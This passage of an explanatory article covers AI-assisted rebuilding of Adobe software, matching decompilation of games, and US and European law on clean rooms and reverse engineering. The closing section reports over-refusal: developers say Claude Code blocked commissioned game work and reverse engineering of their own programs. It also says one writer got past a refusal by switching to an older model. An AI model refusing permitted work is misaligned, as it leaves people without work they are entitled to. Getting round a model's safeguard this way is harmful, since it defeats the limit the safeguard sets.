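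The programs are usable but incomplete. In Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), Ernie Smith was editing an image within a couple of minutes, but found the colour pickers and secondary menus rough. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) found that some commands were present but did not behave like Adobe's, and that complex Photoshop files often did not transfer properly. Thomas had hoped to match Adobe completely within a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026) reported that the project's later roadmap estimated it was 45% ready for real work and needed another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of AI-agent work to match Adobe fully.

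The gaps might help Thomas in a lawsuit. Someone who rebuilds a program without seeing its code gets hidden details wrong, so a clone that reproduced Photoshop's obscure internal quirks would look more suspicious than one that missed them.

### Source that compiles back to the original

Game hobbyists often aim for a much stricter target called matching decompilation, which means writing source code that the original compiler turns into the original program, byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that projects for *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* all reached major milestones within a few weeks in autumn 2026.

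A hobbyist first runs a copy of the game through a disassembler such as Ghidra, which turns the bytes into the processor's elementary instructions and shows roughly where each function begins and ends. The hobbyist also has to find out which compiler the studio used, and with which settings, because two compilers seldom produce the same bytes from the same source. After that the work proceeds one function at a time. Suppose that a game contains these instructions, simplified and invented for illustration:

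```text
      compare health with 100
      if not greater, go to END
      set health to 100
END:  return health
```

The function stops a player's health from rising above 100. A first attempt at the source, in the programming language C, might be:

```c
int cap_health(int health) {
    if (health <= 100) return health;
    return 100;
}
```

This gives the right answer for every input. But a compiler that rearranges little would turn it into different instructions, with two separate returns. A comparison tool such as objdiff shows the mismatch line by line, and the hobbyist tries again:

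```c
int cap_health(int health) {
    if (health > 100) health = 100;
    return health;
}
```

The instructions now match, so the hobbyist moves on to the next function. When every function matches, the hobbyist compiles the whole game and checks it against the original file. Other people can then adapt the source, for example to run the game in widescreen or at a higher frame rate.

The method suits AI agents because each attempt passes or fails automatically, so an agent can guess, compile, compare and guess again for hours. Several agents can also work on different functions at once. TechSpot describes a developer who used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game from its compiled program. But it also notes that many of the projects in the news build on five or six years of work by volunteers, and that AI mostly finished the part where such projects used to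 stall. ArtCraft has no comparable test, because no automatic check can determine whether a brush feels like Photoshop's.

Some of those volunteers were unhappy with the change. Luke Street, who also publishes objdiff, created the website decomp.dev in 2024 to track the progress of matching projects and attract contributors. In October 2026 he announced that he was winding it down. He objected to careless AI-generated work and to people forking existing projects, according to Adam (2026), in *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had "broken the community aspect". The headline of Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, instead blames AI for making the work too easy. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain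 the Community*, reported that the site still tracks existing projects but no longer has a public index or accepts new entries.

### The two-team clean room

Clean rooms became famous through the IBM PC. IBM released the computer in 1981 and built it mostly from parts anyone could buy, but it held the copyright in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine and connects programs to the hardware. It had printed the BIOS source code in a manual. A rival needed a BIOS that behaved the same way but did not copy IBM's. IBM sued two manufacturers, Corona and Eagle, for copying too much, and both agreed to stop.

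Compaq and Phoenix avoided this by dividing the work. One group read IBM's code and described what each part had to do, but not how it did it. A second group that had never seen the code wrote a new BIOS from that description. Lawyers usually check the description before the second group receives it, and the company keeps records of who saw what. Altai used much the same procedure for OSCAR 3.5.

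In *NEC v. Intel*, a California case decided in 1989, NEC used a clean room to test whether copying explained the similarities between its microcode and Intel's. Microcode is the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, and an NEC engineer had studied Intel's before writing NEC's. For the lawsuit, NEC hired an outsider who had not seen Intel's version to write microcode for the same task. His code resembled Intel's in many of the places where NEC's did, so the judge concluded that those similarities resulted from the constraints of the hardware.

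If one model reads the original program and writes the replacement in a single session, there is no clean-room separation. Using separate sessions restores some of it, because logs can show every file each session opened. This can make the separation easier to prove than one between two groups of colleagues who can talk informally, but it cannot keep out code that the model saw in training.

Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* therefore goes too far in arguing that AI has made the clean room meaningless. The worry is reasonable for chardet, because Claude had almost certainly trained on its old source, but it is much smaller for Photoshop. The Computer History Museum published the source of the 1990 version in 2013, but Adobe has not released the current code, so Claude has probably never seen it. If Thomas's account is accurate, he also did not need a wall, because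 nobody on his side read Adobe's code.

A more realistic risk for ArtCraft is copying from open-source programs that do the same jobs, such as the image editors GIMP and Krita. Both are under the GPL, whereas Thomas released his programs under the permissive MIT and Apache licences. Earlier Claude models sometimes recited public projects in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, so ArtCraft could contain GIMP code without Thomas knowing. A scanner could find code copied from GIMP, unlike code copied from Adobe, because GIMP's source is in the scanners' indexes.

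A version of NEC's experiment is also now easy to run. If Adobe pointed to a suspicious similarity, Thomas could give the same public specification to several models from other developers and check whether the similarity also appeared in their output.

### Copying in order to study

The two leading American cases on copying a program in order to study it were both about video games.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console without paying for a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three cartridges, disassembled the compiled code into readable instructions, and printed them out. They compared the printouts to work out what a cartridge needed in order to run, then described those requirements in a manual for writing new games, which contained none of Sega's code. The Ninth Circuit held that the printouts were copies, but that the copying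 was fair use because disassembly was "the only way to gain access to the ideas and functional elements" and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want that access.

*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this to a direct competitor. Connectix extracted the BIOS from a PlayStation and ran it repeatedly while developing its substitute for the console. Sony argued that Connectix had made far more copies than it needed. The Ninth Circuit gave the number of copies little weight, reasoning that a rule against repeated copying would only reward less efficient engineering. It accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but held that copyright gave Sony no monopoly on machines that play its games. It was essential to the result that the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

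Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix would help a developer who lets an agent decompile a small part of Photoshop to find out how it stores something that Adobe has not documented. They would help less if the agent decompiled the entire program, because most of what Photoshop does is visible on the screen, and Adobe publishes much of the rest. Accolade and Connectix could not learn what they needed without examining the code.

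### Why a matching decompilation is in greater danger

A matching project also begins by copying a program in order to read it, but its finished work is a copy too. Copyright protects compiled code as well as source, so anyone who compiles the finished source makes an exact copy of the studio's program. The source itself is at least a close translation of the compiled code. Accolade and Connectix won because their final products did not contain Sega's and Sony's expression, whereas a matching project must reproduce all of the studio's expression to succeed.

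In the `cap_health` example, the first attempt worked perfectly, and the hobbyist rejected it only because the studio had written the function differently. A clean room is designed to remove every similarity the task does not require, while matching deliberately adds such similarities, function by function. The *Altai* test would filter out a single function like this as unprotected. But a complete game contains thousands of functions, and the way its developers divided and arranged them would give a court much to protect.

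Guadamuz writes that decompiled code is a functional approximation that probably shares no code with the original. This fairly describes ordinary decompilation, which loses the comments and names. It does not describe a matching decompilation project, whose source may use different names but compiles to a program identical to the original.

Hobbyists have some defenses against a copyright claim. They usually work on old games, publish the code without pictures or music, and require players to supply their own copy of the game. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* repeats the claim that such projects contain no copyrighted material, but this is true only of the art and sound. Requiring players to own the game is a better defense on market harm, since each player has paid for a copy, or should have. It would not help much if the studio still sells a new edition.

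Game companies have seldom tested these arguments. In 2020 Nintendo had copies of a ready-to-run computer version of *Super Mario 64* taken down, but not the decompiled source. In 2021 Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, sued the people behind re3, which reconstructed the source of two of its older games. re3 did not aim to match the original games byte for byte, and it too required players to supply the original files. The suit has produced no reported ruling on whether the code infringed. If studios tolerated these projects because they took years and reached few people, AI could lead them to object more often.

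### The European rules

European law gives people more freedom than American law to study a program by watching it run, but less freedom to decompile it. The most important ruling came after SAS also sued World Programming in London, and the High Court asked the European Court of Justice what copyright in a program covers. World Programming had bought a licensed copy of SAS's software, studied how it behaved, and written a program that did the same things, without ever seeing the source code.

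In May 2012 the European Court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file formats are not protected forms of expression of that program. It also held that a licensed user may observe, study and test a program to discover the ideas behind it, as long as the user does not infringe the owner's exclusive rights. The London court then rejected SAS's claims over the software and found for SAS only on World Programming's manual, which had reproduced too much of SAS's wording. Under these rulings, it would be lawful in Europe for ArtCraft to copy what Photoshop does and read its PSD files, but copying Adobe's help pages could infringe.

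A European directive on computer programs lets a lawful user decompile a program without permission if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs, the information needed for this is not already readily available, and the user decompiles only the necessary parts. The user may not give the results to other people unless interoperability requires it, or use them to create a program with substantially similar expression. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any conditions in the contract.

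A published matching decompilation breaks nearly all of these conditions. It covers the whole program, is shared with everyone, and is meant to be as similar as possible to the original in its expression. A hobbyist in Germany therefore has a weaker defence than one in California, who can at least argue fair use.

### Licence terms and the look of the screen

Rebuilding a program can breach a contract even if it infringes no copyright. Commercial licences often forbid reverse engineering, and American courts have enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a verdict against a company that had studied a rival's design software despite a ban in the licence. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), the Eighth Circuit ruled against volunteers who had reverse-engineered Blizzard's games to build a free online server for them. The volunteers had accepted licence terms that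 forbade this, and they had also violated the federal ban on bypassing technical locks. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), however, the Fifth Circuit held that a Louisiana law allowing such bans conflicted with federal copyright law.

Breach of contract is probably Adobe's easiest argument, although it depends on facts that only a lawsuit would reveal. Anyone who runs Photoshop to compare it with PhotoCraft normally has to accept Adobe's terms. Adobe would then have to show that watching the program counts as reverse engineering under those terms, and prove its losses from the breach. It could not easily bring this claim against later developers who only read Thomas's code and never accepted the terms.

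In Europe, the directive voids contract terms that forbid observing, studying and testing a program, or decompiling it for interoperability. In the SAS dispute, US and British courts reached opposite results on the contract claim. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce the $79 million judgment from North Carolina because British courts had already rejected that claim.

The screens raise a separate problem, because Thomas wants his programs to have a familiar layout. Copyright can protect a drawing on a screen even when the code behind it is new. In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), which concerned the windows and icons of the Macintosh, the Ninth Circuit held that ideas such as overlapping windows were free to copy. Because there were few ways to express those ideas, only a virtually identical copy would infringe what remained. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that copyright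 in a program does not cover its graphical interface, but that the interface can be protected as a separate work if its design is original and not dictated by its function. An ordinary arrangement of tools and panels would be hard to protect under either ruling, but copying Adobe's icons pixel by pixel would be an unnecessary risk.

Games carry more copyright risk because much of a game is its appearance. In *Tetris Holding v. Xio* (2012), a company wrote its own code for a falling-block game and believed it had taken only the rules. A New Jersey judge ruled that it had infringed, because it had also copied the look of the pieces and the size of the playing field, which the rules did not require. If an agent clones a recent game purely by watching it, the clone can therefore infringe even if it shares no code with the original.

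Patents could also matter, because a clean room offers no protection against them. Adobe sued its rival Macromedia in 2000 over a patent on tabbed panels, and a jury awarded Adobe $2.8 million in 2002. That patent has expired, but Adobe has newer ones.

### Is software copyright losing its force?

*As predicted, it's happening*, a November 2026 article on Walled Culture, a site critical of copyright, argues that projects like ArtCraft make copyright in commercial software moot. Clean-room work used to be so slow and expensive that companies did it only for major products. Now AI does the hard part, and people are building tools that automate the rest. One tool, REA, lets an agent inspect an application without its source code, explain how a feature works and build a version of it for another program.

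The argument is right about costs but overstates the change in the law. Copyright never stopped anyone from writing a new program that did what Photoshop does. Adobe's protection came largely from the years of work this required. In 2002 the law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer explained that the law could usually leave reverse engineering alone because it was slow and costly enough to give the original maker time to recover its investment. If a developer with an AI subscription can do it in weeks, that reason weakens, even though no rule has changed.

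These cases are less difficult for lawyers who apply existing doctrine. Under Lemley and Samuelson's distinction between reimplementing an interface and copying its implementation, ArtCraft, as Thomas describes it, is lawful and matching decompilation is not. PhotoCraft's 45% also supports Meeker's point that maintaining a rewrite is a heavy burden. But even if existing doctrine sorts cases correctly, software companies may have much less protection in practice than they had before. If Congress decides that this is a problem, it has a precedent in its 1984 law on computer chips. Rivals could copy chips cheaply by photographing them, so Congress created a separate ten-year right in chip designs instead of extending copyright to cover them.

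### Adobe's silence and Anthropic's limits

There are no reports that Adobe has sued Thomas or commented on ArtCraft. Guadamuz wrote in October that litigation would not surprise him, and a month later Walled Culture still expected lawsuits rather than reporting any. Thomas has since added word processing, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design to the suite, so Microsoft and others also have a reason to watch it.

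Anthropic acted sooner, but against games. From late October, developers complained that Claude Code refused to work on them. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds digital versions of board wargames for clients, objected that a rule against games "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Another commenter answered that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless the clients held the rights. Copyright law partly supports that reply, because someone who has only bought a board game cannot license copies of its map and artwork, though anyone may use its rules.

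On 2 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* quoted Anthropic employee Addy Osmani confirming that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions for Opus 5.5 to steer it away from "recreating someone else's specific game". Osmani said that using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks Anthropic's usage policy, that work on original games should continue, and that the company was still adjusting the wording.

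The limit is wider than copyright in that it can block a game that borrows only rules, which are free to use. It is narrower in that the two sentences, as Osmani described them, do not mention office or design software, so they would not have stopped ArtCraft. Some developers also reported that Claude refused to reverse-engineer anything, including their own programs, though Anthropic has not confirmed such a rule. Walled Culture expects such restrictions to push people towards open-weight models. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, met a refusal while checking his own software and was able to continue by switching to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.
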